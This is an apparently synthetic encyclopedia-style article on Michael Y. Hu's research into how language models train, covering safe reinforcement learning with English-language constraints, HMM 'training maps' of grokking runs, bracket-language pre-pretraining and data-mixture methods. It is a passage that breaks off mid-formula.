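# Michael Y. Hu: research on how language models are trained

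## From Princeton to New York University, 2017–2022

Michael Y. Hu is a doctoral student at New York University (NYU) who studies how language models learn and what data they should learn from. On a home page from June 2026, Hu calls the subject "the science of training language models, with a focus on data". Most of the papers are about how a model changes during training and how different data would have changed it.

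### How a language model trains

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Its predictions depend on its weights, the numbers it uses to turn input into output. Even a small model has hundreds of millions of weights. They start at random values, and training adjusts them. The training software passes a batch of text through the model, measures how far the predictions were from the actual next tokens, moves every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats the process with the next batch.

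That error is the loss. For a text of N tokens,

loss = −(1/N) Σ log p(token | all the tokens before it),

where the sum runs over the N tokens. A model that gave the right token a probability of one in four every time would have a loss of about 1.39. Researchers often report the exponential of the loss instead, the perplexity, which here is 4: the model is as uncertain as if it had four equally likely tokens to choose from. Since a model can reach a low loss on its training text by memorising it, the number to watch is the validation loss, which researchers compute on text that they kept out of training.

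People usually want a language model that can do things like answer science questions or write code, not just predict text. A downstream task tests one such ability. Loss and downstream results do not necessarily improve together.

Researchers also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during a run so that they can later find out when an ability appeared. A random seed fixes the chance elements of the run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seeds end with different weights, and one may learn a task much later than the other. Hu's 2023 paper on training runs tries to explain these differences.

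In *Always Learning, Always Mixing*, Hu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) trained models of 150 to 530 million weights on 3.2 to 10.5 billion tokens from five sources, including scientific papers, Reddit and general web pages. Developers must decide how much of each source to use in each phase of training: pretraining on a large mass of general text, midtraining, where they increase the share of high-quality sources, and instruction tuning on examples of requests with good responses.

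### Education and employment

Hu studied computer science at Princeton from 2017 to 2021, with minors in statistics and machine learning and in robotics. Hu's advisers were Karthik Narasimhan, a computer scientist who works on language and on agents that learn by trial and error, and Tom Griffiths, who holds posts in psychology and computer science and builds computational models of human thought. They supervised Hu's senior thesis, *Case Studies on the Interaction Between Machine Learning and Language*, which won the department's Outstanding Computer Science Senior Thesis Prize in 2021. Part of the thesis modelled how people handle word analogies. In an October 2022 CV, Hu also lists two summer internships at the games company Roblox, one spent building a filter for abusive text, and four coauthored biology papers from 2017 to 2022 on ribosomal RNA and stem cells.

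In September 2021 Hu became the first employee of Yobi, a New York startup that predicts people's behaviour for advertisers. Hu's home page lists the job as lasting two years, while Hu's 2025 résumé and the university's profile list it as lasting one. The 2022 CV probably explains the difference, since it lists Hu as a full-time software engineer until September 2022 and as a part-time research scientist from then on, alongside the doctorate.

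Hu began a doctorate at NYU's Center for Data Science in autumn 2022. The US National Science Foundation supports it with a Graduate Research Fellowship, which runs from 2022 to 2027 and pays $45,000 a year for three years. Hu had received an honourable mention in the same competition a year earlier.

Hu names Kyunghyun Cho and Tal Linzen as advisers. Cho, a machine learning researcher, is a professor of computer science and data science at NYU and was a senior fellow at the drug company Genentech until January 2026, according to the guest biography for the Super Data Science Podcast's *Attention, World Models and the Future of AI*. Linzen comes from linguistics and is an associate professor of linguistics and data science at NYU. Linzen's Computation and Psycholinguistics Lab, which includes Hu, studies language with computational models and experiments on people. NYU Center for Data Science's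 *Tal Linzen analyzes what makes some sentences difficult to read* (2026) describes one example, an eye-tracking study by Linzen's student William Timkey and others. They found that language models predict a reader's first pass through a misleading sentence but not the jumps back to reread it.

Hu's profile at the NYU Center for Data Science lists a different pair of advisers, Cho and the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake, while the biographical note on the same page lists Lake and Linzen. Lake wrote a 2024 workshop paper with Hu, according to ML Anthology, so the profile may reflect an earlier arrangement. Cho and Linzen, but not Lake, are coauthors of the 2026 paper on data mixtures.

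Apart from a Microsoft internship in summer 2025, Hu appears to have been at NYU ever since. The NYU Center for Data Science still listed Hu on its *PhD Students* page in October 2026. Hu's home page described Hu as a "fourth-year" student in June 2026, so Hu would have started a fifth year that autumn.

The standard computer science bibliography dblp combines Hu's publications with those of an older business scholar of the same name, whose papers go back to 1993. Of the 26 journal articles in that entry, only the 2023 paper on training runs is by this Hu, so the totals can't be used to measure Hu's output.

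### Prohibitions in plain English

Hu's two machine learning papers from before the doctorate study agents that learn to act, and the new element in both is human language. The earlier paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2020), began as a junior-year project with Narasimhan in spring 2020. It concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Hu and Tsung-Yen Yang contributed equally. The paper appeared in 2021 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, which chose it for a spotlight presentation.

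An agent that cares only about reward may do damage on the way. The authors' example is a cleaning robot that knocks over the television because the television stands on the shortest path. Safe reinforcement learning therefore adds constraints, but an expert normally has to write them as mathematics. To forbid an agent to enter lava before it has visited water, the expert would write something like

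Σₜ 1[in lava at time t] · 1[no visit to water before t] = 0,

where each bracket counts as 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Yang and colleagues wanted the agent to learn from the English sentence instead. In their formulation the agent looks for the behaviour π that makes the expected reward J_R(π) as large as possible while the expected cost J_C(π) stays at or below h_C(x), the limit that the sentence x sets.

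No suitable test existed, so they built one, HazardWorld. In its simpler version, an agent moves around a 13-by-13 grid and sees only the 7-by-7 area around it. A ball, a box and a key bring rewards of 1, 2 and 3. The grid also contains lava, water and grass, and each episode comes with one sentence about what to avoid. Some sentences limit how often the agent may enter a hazard ("You can get in lava, but only once"). Others set a minimum distance from a hazard, or forbid something only after another event ("Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass"). Crowd workers wrote 984 such sentences for the grid and 2,381 for a harder version with a simulated robot and moving obstacles. Collecting them all cost about $1,500.

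The authors trained agents on 80% of the sentences and tested them on the rest. For the grid, they also changed the task between training and testing, so that the key subtracted 3 points instead of adding 3. The agent had to learn this new task without any penalty signal for breaking the rule, so it had to rely on what it had learned about sentences.

Their agent, POLCO, has two networks. The constraint interpreter takes the sentence and the visible squares and produces an estimate of how many violations the sentence allows and a mask, which is a grid of zeros and ones that marks the forbidden squares. For rules that depend on earlier events, it also keeps a memory of where the agent has been. The policy network takes the view, the mask and a running count of violations, and picks a move. They trained the interpreter first, on data from an agent that moved at random, because a policy trained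 alongside a half-trained interpreter learns to follow the wrong masks. They then trained the policy with an existing algorithm that alternates between updating the policy to increase the reward and moving it to the nearest policy that satisfies the constraint.

POLCO earned up to 11 times the reward of the earlier approaches and reduced violations by a factor of up to 1.8. The most telling comparison is with a network of almost the same size that takes in the sentence and the view together, without a separate interpreter. On the grid, that network broke the rules more often and in most cases failed to learn the new task. Keeping the interpreter separate also lets several rules apply at once by adding up their masks. POLCO outperformed the other agents under several rules at once too, although it had trained on one rule at a time.

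Both headline figures are best cases, and the paper has no error bars. Violations rose by two-thirds without the mask, but from a level close to zero. The method also limits violations on average but does not rule them out, which would matter a great deal for a real robot. Yang and colleagues themselves wrote that scores on HazardWorld left much room for improvement, and that the interpreter needed explicit labels of what was forbidden where. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) later addressed the need for labels. It reused the grid and used pre-trained language models to predict violations, so its agent trained without access to the true costs. The agent was somewhat too cautious as a result, since the predictor can misclassify a risky but permitted move as a violation.

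### Human descriptions as a training signal

Hu, the fifth of ten authors, worked on the second paper between December 2021 and May 2022, while at Yobi. In *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) asked whether an agent can pick up human habits of thought from the way people describe things. An inductive bias is whatever leads a learner to prefer one explanation over another when the evidence fits both. For instance, people tend to expect lines, symmetry and familiar shapes.

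To study this, they needed puzzles that reflect human expectations. They showed people a 4 by 4 board of red and white tiles with one tile covered, and asked what colour that tile should be if a very simple rule had produced the board. They filled in the answer, covered another tile and passed the board to the next person, and so on down a long chain. They used the 500 most common boards as a sample of what people find natural. For comparison, they trained a small neural network to guess covered tiles on these boards, which it did with over 99% accuracy, and had it generate boards by the same chain procedure. The network's boards had about as many red tiles as the human ones but looked far less orderly.

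The agent had to uncover all the red tiles on a hidden board while uncovering as few white ones as possible. It practised on many boards to learn what boards are generally like, an approach called meta-learning. People did better than the agent on the human-made boards, but the agent did better on the machine-made boards, even though it had trained only on human-made ones.

The remedy was a second task during training. While choosing tiles, the agent also had to predict a numerical summary of a description of the hidden board:

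total loss = reinforcement learning loss + c × (error in predicting the description),

with c setting how much the second task counts. The authors tried several kinds of description. Volunteers wrote some in their own words, 9 to 12 for each board. A template produced others, which merely listed the row and column of every red tile. A third kind came from DreamCoder, a system that searches for short programs to draw each board. In one setting DreamCoder uses only basic commands such as "move" and "turn left", and in another it can also store a sequence that it uses often as a new command, so that a U shape, for example, becomes a single step. As a control, one agent had to predict the plain tile colours.

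| What the agent also had to predict | Boards it did better on | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Machine-made | < 0.0001 |
| The tile colours | No clear difference | 0.252 |
| Template descriptions | Machine-made | 0.0016 |
| People's descriptions | Human-made | < 0.0001 |
| Programs from basic commands | No clear difference | 0.11 |
| Programs with stored commands | Human-made | < 0.0001 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the agent were equally good on both kinds of board. Only people's descriptions and the programs with stored commands gave the human pattern. Kumar and colleagues argue that both use abstraction, packing several tiles into one concept. Boards that people described briefly also tended to have short programs, but only when DreamCoder could store commands.

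One could attribute the contrast between the written descriptions to the software that turned sentences into numbers, which might handle ordinary English better than lists of coordinates. That objection does not apply to the two sets of programs, which show the same contrast.

The agent that learned from people's descriptions did better on the human-made boards and worse on the machine-made ones than the agent with no second task. The authors count both changes as success because both made the agent more human-like, even though only one improved its performance.

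*Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Awards* (Agarwal, Oh and colleagues, 2022) lists the paper as one of 13 Outstanding Papers in the main track and calls it "a clean approach to incorporating human biases". There were 9,634 full submissions that year (NeurIPS, 2022), so about one in 740 received the award.

It is unclear whether the method would work outside a 16-tile puzzle. Kumar and colleagues expected that collecting enough human descriptions would become prohibitively expensive in larger environments, and suggested that a model trained on a few of them might write the rest. Using programs is also difficult, because someone must first design a set of basic commands for each new domain.

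## Modelling training runs with hidden states, 2023

Early in the doctorate, Hu moved from studying agents to studying training. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied what happens inside a network when one training run falls behind another that differs only in its random seed. They measured the weights throughout training and fitted a hidden Markov model (HMM), which represents a sequence of measurements as the result of jumps among a few unobserved states. This let them describe each run as a path through the states and compare the paths of fast and slow runs.

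Hu wrote the paper with Angelica Chen, Naomi Saphra and Cho. Chen, who was also Cho's doctoral student at the time, studies how language models train and how to use that knowledge to help them learn from feedback. In a 2024 talk, *Misleading Endpoints*, Chen described a feature of a network that seemed unrelated to performance at the end of training but had shaped what the network learned at the start. Saphra has, since at least 2019, studied how language models change during training, and helped create the MultiBERTs, 25 copies of the language model BERT trained with different seeds.

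The four first presented the idea as *Latent State Transitions in Training Dynamics* at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML. The full paper, subtitled *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics*, appeared in the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research in December 2023.

### Grokking

Differences between seeds are especially large in grokking, a sudden rise in accuracy on new examples long after a network has memorised its training examples. The standard example is modular addition, in which the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. It trains on 3,831 of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon gets those right but does little better than chance on the others until much later, when its accuracy on them rises sharply.

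Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) summarise the usual explanation in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research. During the long plateau, the network gradually builds a general method of addition while still relying on memorised answers. Accuracy jumps when the general method takes over and the network discards those answers. Barez and colleagues also warn that these experiments differ from language-model pretraining in the amount of data, the number of passes through it and other settings, and that nobody has shown that the quantitative results apply to pretraining.

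### From weights to a training map

Hu and colleagues reduced each checkpoint to 14 summary measurements because fitting an HMM to the weights themselves would be impractical. Their Gaussian HMM requires estimating how every pair of inputs varies together. For each state, that would take about 5 billion numbers with 100,000 weights, but it takes only 105 with the 14 measurements.

Nine of the measurements describe how the weights are spread out:

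- the L1 norm (the sum of their absolute values), the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) and the ratio of the two
- the mean, median and variance of the weights
- the mean, median and variance of the biases, which are constants that the network adds in its layers.

The other five describe what the layers do to their inputs. Three are the spectral norm, which is the most a layer can stretch a vector, and the mean and variance of the singular values, which are the amounts of stretching in different directions. The last two are the trace (the sum of a weight matrix's diagonal entries) and its ratio to the spectral norm.

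These quantities have very different scales, so the authors standardised each one within each run:

z = (measurement − its mean) / its standard deviation.

They calculated the mean and standard deviation from at most the first 1,000 checkpoints.

The HMM assumes that a run is in one of K states at every checkpoint. The next state depends only on the current one, and the measurements in state k follow a normal distribution with mean μₖ and covariance Cₖ. The Baum–Welch algorithm fits the model without labelled states. It starts from a guess at the parameters and calculates how likely each checkpoint is to belong to each state. It then uses those probabilities to improve the means, covariances and transition probabilities, and repeats both steps. Since one HMM is fitted to all the seeds for a task, a state has the same meaning in every run.

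Adding states makes it easier to fit the data but harder to interpret the result. To choose the number, the authors held out a fifth of the runs and minimised the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = p ln n − 2 ln L,

where p is the number of parameters, n the number of observations and L the likelihood of the data under the model. Modular addition needed six states. Simpler methods needed many more: 15 for an HMM that used only the L2 norm, and 16, the most the authors allowed, for k-means clustering, which ignores the order of the checkpoints.

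The result is a training map, a diagram with a circle for each state and an arrow for each move that at least one run makes. The difference μₖ − μⱼ shows how the measurements change when a run moves from state j to state k. The authors also labelled each state with the three measurements that most affect whether the HMM assigns a checkpoint to it.

Nguyen Hung Quang found a significant error in an earlier version of the paper, and Hu and colleagues thanked Quang when they corrected it. The error was probably in the ranking behind these labels, since copies of the paper contain two different formulas for it. One uses the diagonal entries of Cₖ⁻¹, which favours measurements that vary little within state k. It treats the probability of a state as depending only on how well that state fits the checkpoint, but the fit of the other states matters too. For example, a measurement with the same narrow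 range in every state would rank high, although it can't help to tell the states apart. The other formula accounts for the competing states by taking the size of

Cₖ⁻¹(μₖ − zₜ) − Σₕ P(state h at time t) · Cₕ⁻¹(μₕ − zₜ).

In the example, the two terms cancel, so the measurement correctly scores zero. If this was the error, correcting it would change the labels on the map but not the states, the routes or the regression results below.

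### Detour states

To connect the routes with learning speed, Hu and colleagues calculated how much of its time each run spends in each state. For a run with T checkpoints, the share for state k is

P(k) = (1/T) Σⱼ 1[sⱼ = k],

where sⱼ is the state at checkpoint j, so the sum counts the checkpoints that the run spends in state k. Suppose that a run has ten checkpoints and passes through the states 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3. Its shares are 0.2 for state 1, 0.3 for state 5, 0.2 for state 2 and 0.3 for state 3. The order of the states no longer matters.

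A linear regression then predicts the run's convergence time from these shares. Convergence here means the first moment when accuracy on held-out examples passes a threshold slightly below the maximum, such as 90% for modular addition. A positive coefficient for a state means that runs that spend more time in it tend to converge later.

A state is a detour state if it meets two conditions:

1. Some runs converge without visiting it.
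2. Its coefficient is positive.

In modular addition, states 2 and 5 meet both conditions, with coefficients of 1.19 and 0.95. State 1 has a coefficient of 0.98, slightly above state 5's, but it fails the first condition because every run starts there and none can skip it. The network memorises its training examples in this state, and a run that stays there longer starts to generalise later.

### Forks and straight lines

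The authors trained 40 runs for each of four tasks, and 40 more for each of two altered set-ups. In the table, R² is the fraction of the variation in convergence time that the regression explains. The route difference is the average distance between two runs' shares of time in each state, and is close to zero when all runs divide their time the same way. The states are numbered separately for each set-up.

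| Set-up | R² | p-value | Route difference | Forks in the map | Detour states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 0.977 | < 0.001 | 0.496 | Yes | 2 and 5 |
| Sparse parities | 0.961 | < 0.001 | 0.183 | Yes | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.094 | 0.469 | 0.028 | No | None |
| MNIST | 0.049 | 0.611 | 0.063 | No | None |
| CIFAR-100, destabilised | 0.905 | < 0.001 | 0.806 | Yes | 1 |
| Modular addition, stabilised | 0.514 | < 0.001 | 0.038 | No | None |

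For modular addition they used a transformer (the usual architecture for language models) with a single layer. Some runs converged thousands of epochs (passes through the data) before others. Of three routes they compared, the fastest went straight from state 1 to state 3, where the loss is low. A slower one passed through state 2, and the slowest through states 5 and 2. The L2 norm fell by 1.68 standard deviations from state 1 to state 3, by only 0.59 from state 1 to state 2, and by 2.08 from state 1 to state 5. They concluded that generalisation comes soonest after a "just-right" drop in the norm.

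In sparse parities, the answer depends on only 3 of the 40 input bits, and the network has to learn which ones. Fast runs again took a direct route, and their L2 norm fell early. Slow runs first went through state 0, where the norm was higher.

The other two tasks are image classification. CIFAR-100 has small pictures in 100 categories, and MNIST has handwritten digits. All 40 runs of each task visited the same states in the same order. The R² values are low because the runs differed too little for the regression to find much of a pattern, so they aren't evidence that the HMM described the runs badly.

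In an appendix, the authors also applied the method to the five MultiBERTs runs that have checkpoints from during training. The map forked early, with the average weight at first rising in some runs and falling in others, although all five ended near the same value. The split was not visible in the loss curves. The authors left to future work the question of whether the two groups of models behave differently, which five runs could hardly settle.

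### Adding and removing forks

Image classification, like arithmetic puzzles, can be sensitive to the seed, depending on the network. Hu and colleagues tested this by removing two standard components from the CIFAR-100 network: batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, and residual connections, which let signals bypass layers. The 40 runs then took different routes, and R² rose to 0.905. The altered network was also worse at the task, so they lowered the accuracy threshold from 60% to 40%.

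For modular addition they did the reverse, restoring layer normalisation, another way of rescaling signals, which the experiment they were replicating had left out. They also cut the batch size from 2,048 to 256. The network then converged about 30 times faster, and all seeds followed the same route instead of forking. Memorisation and generalisation still appeared as separate states, but the wait between them was much shorter.

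These experiments show that sensitivity to the seed depends on how one trains the network and not just on the task. The authors made two changes at once in each case, so the experiments don't show which one was responsible. The second change to modular addition is also a little unclear, because one figure caption mentions a lower learning rate instead of a smaller batch. Part of the factor of 30 may come from measuring convergence in epochs, as the results table suggests the authors did. The training set makes 2 batches of 2,048 but 15 batches of 256, so with the smaller batch the network updates its weights about 7.5 times as often in each epoch. If convergence was measured in epochs, the speed-up per update would be closer to fourfold.

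### How much the regression explains

The regression, which has an R² of 0.977, uses the shares from a finished run, so it is not a forecast. The authors say explicitly that they are not predicting convergence from earlier checkpoints. Hu and coauthors took up forecasting later, with a model of training called NeuNeu.

Some of the fit probably follows from the arithmetic of time shares. In the ten-checkpoint example, the run spends 0.3 of its time in state 3, so it must have reached that low-loss state about 70% of the way through. If all runs are equally long, the share for state 3 nearly determines when a run converged. The coefficients are consistent with this, since state 3 has the lowest, at −0.20, and the states that come before it (1, 2 and 5) have similar high values. Time in a detour state therefore seems to delay convergence about as much as the same time in state 1.

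The sign of a coefficient is also weaker evidence than it looks. The shares of time spent in each state add up to 1, so a run can only spend more time in one state by spending less in another. All five coefficients are positive in the destabilised CIFAR-100 runs, which can't mean that every state slows learning. In those runs, only the first condition separates the detour state from the others.

It is still unclear whether detour states cause slow learning. When Hu and his coauthors changed the training set-up, both the detour states and the delays disappeared, but one underlying instability could have caused both. A direct test would push a run into or out of a state without changing anything else. Ziming Liu and coauthors, whose work the paper cites, came closest to this. They held the L2 norm of the weights fixed and found that this could prevent grokking, while a badly chosen norm could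 induce it on new tasks. These results support a causal role for the norm, but not for the detour states.

The states also depend on the 14 measurements, which Hu and colleagues picked by hand, so the HMM cannot detect a change that leaves all of them the same. They acknowledged this, and suggested learning the measurements from data and trying models with weaker assumptions. They also recommended that researchers train with many seeds, since the few unusual runs are often the most informative, though this takes far more compute for a language model than for a one-layer network.

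### Later uses on language models

In *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks*, Hu, Jain and colleagues (2025) presented HMMs to other researchers as a practical tool, along with principal component analysis, an older method for reducing many measurements to a few.

Interpretability researchers study training over time partly because examining a finished network can show which parts a behaviour needs, but not why those parts formed. Barez and colleagues add a safety concern. If an ability can appear after a little more training, tests of an intermediate checkpoint offer limited assurance about the final model. The overall loss may give no warning, because it can fall smoothly while individual abilities jump. Their survey includes Hu's method among the ways to find such changes, since a move between states marks a moment worth examining. They also note that nearly all the evidence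 for early warning signs is retrospective, because researchers usually find a change in a finished run and then look back for signs of it.

The largest test of the method on language models so far supports this. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied 50 pretraining runs of the open Pythia models, with ten seeds for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Saphra was a coauthor, and Hu helped with the training maps. The maps were straight lines except for two runs of the largest model. Both had loss spikes and ended with unusually low scores. They had left the usual route long before their scores fell, by entering state 2 too early and never moving on to state 3.

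HMMs fitted to smaller models could also sort the checkpoints of the largest one. Regressions on the resulting states explained at least 96% of the variation in its final scores, except with the smallest model's HMM, where the figure was 18%. The high figures are less impressive than they look, because each regression had only ten runs and five states, and two runs supplied most of the variation. The practical goal would be to stop a bad run early and save computing time, but the method failed at this because it needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps (84%) to predict the final score reliably.

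Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining: An Analysis of Learning Dynamics*, used the same 14 measurements, with code adapted from Hu's, to study curricula, which present training examples in a deliberate order, often from easy to hard. They trained Pythia models on 300 billion tokens. They sorted the same text by the age at which people learn the words, by how common the words are, and by the variety of verbs, and compared these orders with a random one. A single 410-million-weight run took about 2,730 hours on an A100 graphics processor, so 40 seeds, as in Hu's experiments, would take about 109,000 hours.

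They fitted one HMM to runs of the 14-million-weight model under all four orders. All four orders shared the same five phases but differed in how long the model stayed in each. Sorting by word frequency lengthened the second phase, while the other two curricula lengthened the third. If a curriculum had made the model learn in a different way, its runs might have visited states of their own.

The order still affected the results. When Elgaar and Amiri reversed the verb-variety order for a 31-million-weight model, it lost the accuracy advantage that the original order had given it late in training. Differences in training stability between curricula and random order were clearest in small models and narrower at 410 million weights.

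The shared phases are good evidence that the curricula didn't lead to completely different courses of learning, but only for a very small model and at the level of detail that five states and 14 measurements allow. The curricula also changed the order of the text's sources as well as its difficulty. Sorting by word frequency, for instance, moved computer code towards the beginning of training and general web pages towards the end, so the experiment can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of source.

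## Choosing what language models train on, 2024–2026

From 2024 Hu worked less on explaining training runs and more on choosing the data for them. As part of this, he helped organise the second BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on a child-sized amount of text. Children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13 (Mueller, Ross and colleagues, 2024, *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*), while ordinary language models train on trillions. The call for papers, *The 2nd BabyLM Challenge* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2024), allowed entrants to assemble their own text but limited them to 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track.

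Performance was strongly linked to computing power across the 31 submissions, even with so little text. The best submissions changed the training text, the training objective or the architecture, and the winner was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words.

### Brackets before English

Hu's own attempt to get more out of limited text uses pre-pretraining, in which a model trains briefly on a formal language (a set of strings that follow exact rules) before it sees any English. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) asked which formal languages prepare a model well. NYU announced that the paper had won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2025, a leading conference on computational linguistics.

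They compared four languages:

| Language | Sample string | Rule | Hierarchical | Definable in C-RASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Dyck | `((()))` | One type of bracket, and every bracket closes | Yes | Yes |
| k-Dyck | `([{}])` | k types, and the last to open closes first | Yes | No |
| k-Shuffle Dyck | `([{])}` | k types, and pairs may cross | Yes | Yes |
| ww | `123123` | The second half repeats the first | No | No |

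The last two columns correspond to two hypotheses about what helps. One is that the language should contain hierarchical dependencies, as English does. In "the keys that the man lost are here", the pair "man … lost" sits inside the pair "keys … are". The other is that a transformer should be able to learn the language in a way that still works on strings longer than those in training. To decide which languages meet this condition, the authors used C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting. Any language that C-RASP can define can be recognised by some transformer, and earlier research had linked C-RASP to success on longer strings.

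Crossing brackets look messier than nested ones but are easier to check by counting. A string is valid if, for every type of bracket,

- the number closed never exceeds the number opened at any point
- the two numbers are equal at the end.

When brackets don't have to nest, 64 running counts are enough to track 64 types, and storing the counts after n opening brackets takes memory that grows only with the logarithm of n. Nested brackets also require remembering the order, because only one sequence of closing brackets is correct, so the memory needed grows in proportion to n.

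In the main experiment, Hu and colleagues first trained Pythia models with 160 million weights on one of the formal languages for 500 to 4,000 steps, then on about 665 million tokens of English web text for 10,000 steps. For comparison, they trained other models that skipped the first stage or spent it on random zeros and ones, random integers, or extra English from the same source. The extra English is the most important control because it tests whether training on brackets helps more than training on the same amount of ordinary text.

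The table gives results at the best duration for each formal language and at 500 steps for the controls. Grammar accuracy is how often the model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. The retrieval test measures loss on passages that repeat a list of words.

| What came before the English | Loss on English | Grammar accuracy | Retrieval loss |
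|---|---|---|---|
| k-Shuffle Dyck (64 types) | 3.741 | 71.8% | 3.297 |
| k-Dyck (64 types) | 3.743 | 71.9% | 3.338 |
| 1-Dyck | 3.760 | 71.7% | 3.373 |
| ww | 3.792 | 71.4% | 3.341 |
| Extra English | 3.754 | 71.0% | 3.354 |
| Random integers | 3.798 | 71.2% | 3.409 |
| Random zeros and ones | 3.810 | 71.2% | 3.416 |
| Nothing | 3.780 | 71.0% | 3.393 |

Brackets of many types beat extra English on all three measures, which supports the hypothesis about hierarchy. But the gain in grammar is less than one percentage point, about as large as the reported spread in these scores. Extra English also improved loss by two-thirds as much as k-Shuffle Dyck did. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the two-stage procedure, in which the learning rate warms up twice, rather than from the brackets.

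There is less support for the C-RASP hypothesis. k-Shuffle Dyck clearly beat k-Dyck only on retrieval. It needed 500 steps where k-Dyck needed 1,000, but each saved about 3,570 steps of English. 1-Dyck meets both conditions and still did worse than k-Dyck, which meets only one, though the comparison isn't quite fair because 1-Dyck has two symbols and k-Dyck has 128. In the first version, from February 2025, Hu and colleagues wrote that their results supported the combined hypothesis, but in the published version they claim only "modest" support for the C-RASP part.

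The authors tested whether a model could be picking up simple statistics, such as which symbols tend to follow which. They generated imitation data with the same frequencies of single symbols, pairs or triples as k-Shuffle Dyck, but without its rule. All three imitations worked less well than k-Shuffle Dyck, but the closer ones worked better, so local statistics may account for part of the benefit.

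The best-known result comes from a larger model, with 1 billion weights. Without brackets, it trained on 1.63 billion tokens of English. After about 30 million tokens of k-Shuffle Dyck, it reached the same final loss with 1.10 billion tokens in total, brackets included:

saving = 1 − 1.10/1.63 ≈ 33%.

### Which parts of the model the brackets train

A transformer's attention heads let it draw on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. If pre-pretraining helps because the model reuses what it learned from brackets, the heads that handled brackets should still matter after the model has learned English.

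Hu and colleagues identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for k-Shuffle Dyck, a formal language of matched brackets. They then trained the whole model on English before switching off half of the heads. The loss was 4.23 with only the heads that had mattered most for brackets left on, 4.76 with a random half, and 5.90 with only those that had mattered least. Grammar accuracy was 69.1%, 65.2% and 58.3%, respectively.

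This is good evidence that the heads are reused, but it doesn't show what they do. The authors proposed that the heads represent the hierarchical structure of sentences, but heads that only find a matching item far back in the text would be useful for both brackets and English. Some grammar also depended on other heads, since accuracy on subject–verb agreement fell by 12 percentage points when only the bracket heads remained.

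### Replications and a rival explanation

Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar point out in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) that the 33% figure comes from a single run. This is a weakness, given that Hu's 2023 paper had recommended training with many seeds. Riazhskykh and colleagues trained models with three seeds each in English, Albanian, Czech, Danish, Dutch and Finnish. For their smallest models, they tried 48 combinations of natural language, bracket language and tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens). Pre-pretraining helped in all three runs for 20 combinations and hurt in all three for 6, while the outcome depended on the seed for the other 22.

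English had consistent gains in 7 of 8 combinations, the best of the six languages, so the original result largely holds there. Only nested brackets of 128 types with Meta's Llama 3 tokenizer helped every time across all six languages. Gains were smaller with Google's Gemma 3 tokenizer, possibly because it splits numbers into digits. The brackets were written as numbers, so one bracket could become three tokens. With the Llama tokenizer, nested brackets usually beat crossing ones, the reverse of what the C-RASP hypothesis predicts.

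A larger test gave more support to the method but less to its explanation. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, trained models of 500 million to 7 billion weights on up to 100 billion tokens. They tested k-Shuffle Dyck at three model sizes with four data mixtures, and the average score on ten downstream tasks rose by at least 0.6 points in 9 of the 12 cases. An equally long first stage on ordinary text changed the average by no more than 0.4 points at any size. At 3 billion weights, starting with brackets saved at least 21 billion training tokens, and there was still a gain at 7 billion weights. Most configurations were run only once, so the individual differences are uncertain.

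Yamaguchi and colleagues found no consistent link between better grammar and better downstream results. First-stage data helped downstream only when it improved retrieval from far back in the text. This partly fits Hu's results, in which crossing brackets had a clear advantage over nested ones on retrieval. But better retrieval can't be enough on its own, because ww improved it about as much as k-Dyck did and still made the loss on English worse.

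Hierarchy doesn't seem to be necessary either. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used grids of coloured cells in which a fixed rule updates each cell from its neighbours. These patterns have no nested pairs, but training on 164 million tokens of them improved language modelling by up to 6% in models of 400 million to 3 billion weights. Later researchers have adopted Hu's bracket data for comparison. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), for example, uses both Hu's generator and the cellular automata. There is now better evidence that artificial data can help than there is for why it does.

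Formal languages can also test finished models. In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues (2025) put a newly invented grammar in the prompt and asked models whether that grammar could produce a given string. They tested eight models, all available by spring 2025: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano, o3 and o4-mini, two small Gemma 3 models, and a 7-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1. All eight fell to near-chance accuracy on the larger grammars.

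### Aioli and the choice of mixture

Besides deciding what a model trains on first, as in pre-pretraining, researchers must choose the data mixture, which is how much text comes from each source. Trying every mixture would take far too many training runs, so researchers have devised methods to find a good one. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared several of these methods in *Aioli*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. Hu and Mayee Chen of Stanford contributed equally.

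They found that no earlier method reliably beat the simplest option, which is to give every source an equal share. To explain this, they showed that the methods are all versions of one optimisation problem: find the shares that minimise the average loss across sources, given an assumption about how shares affect loss. Three of the four methods they analysed assume that, in each round of training,

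new loss on source i = old loss on source i − Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ pⱼ,

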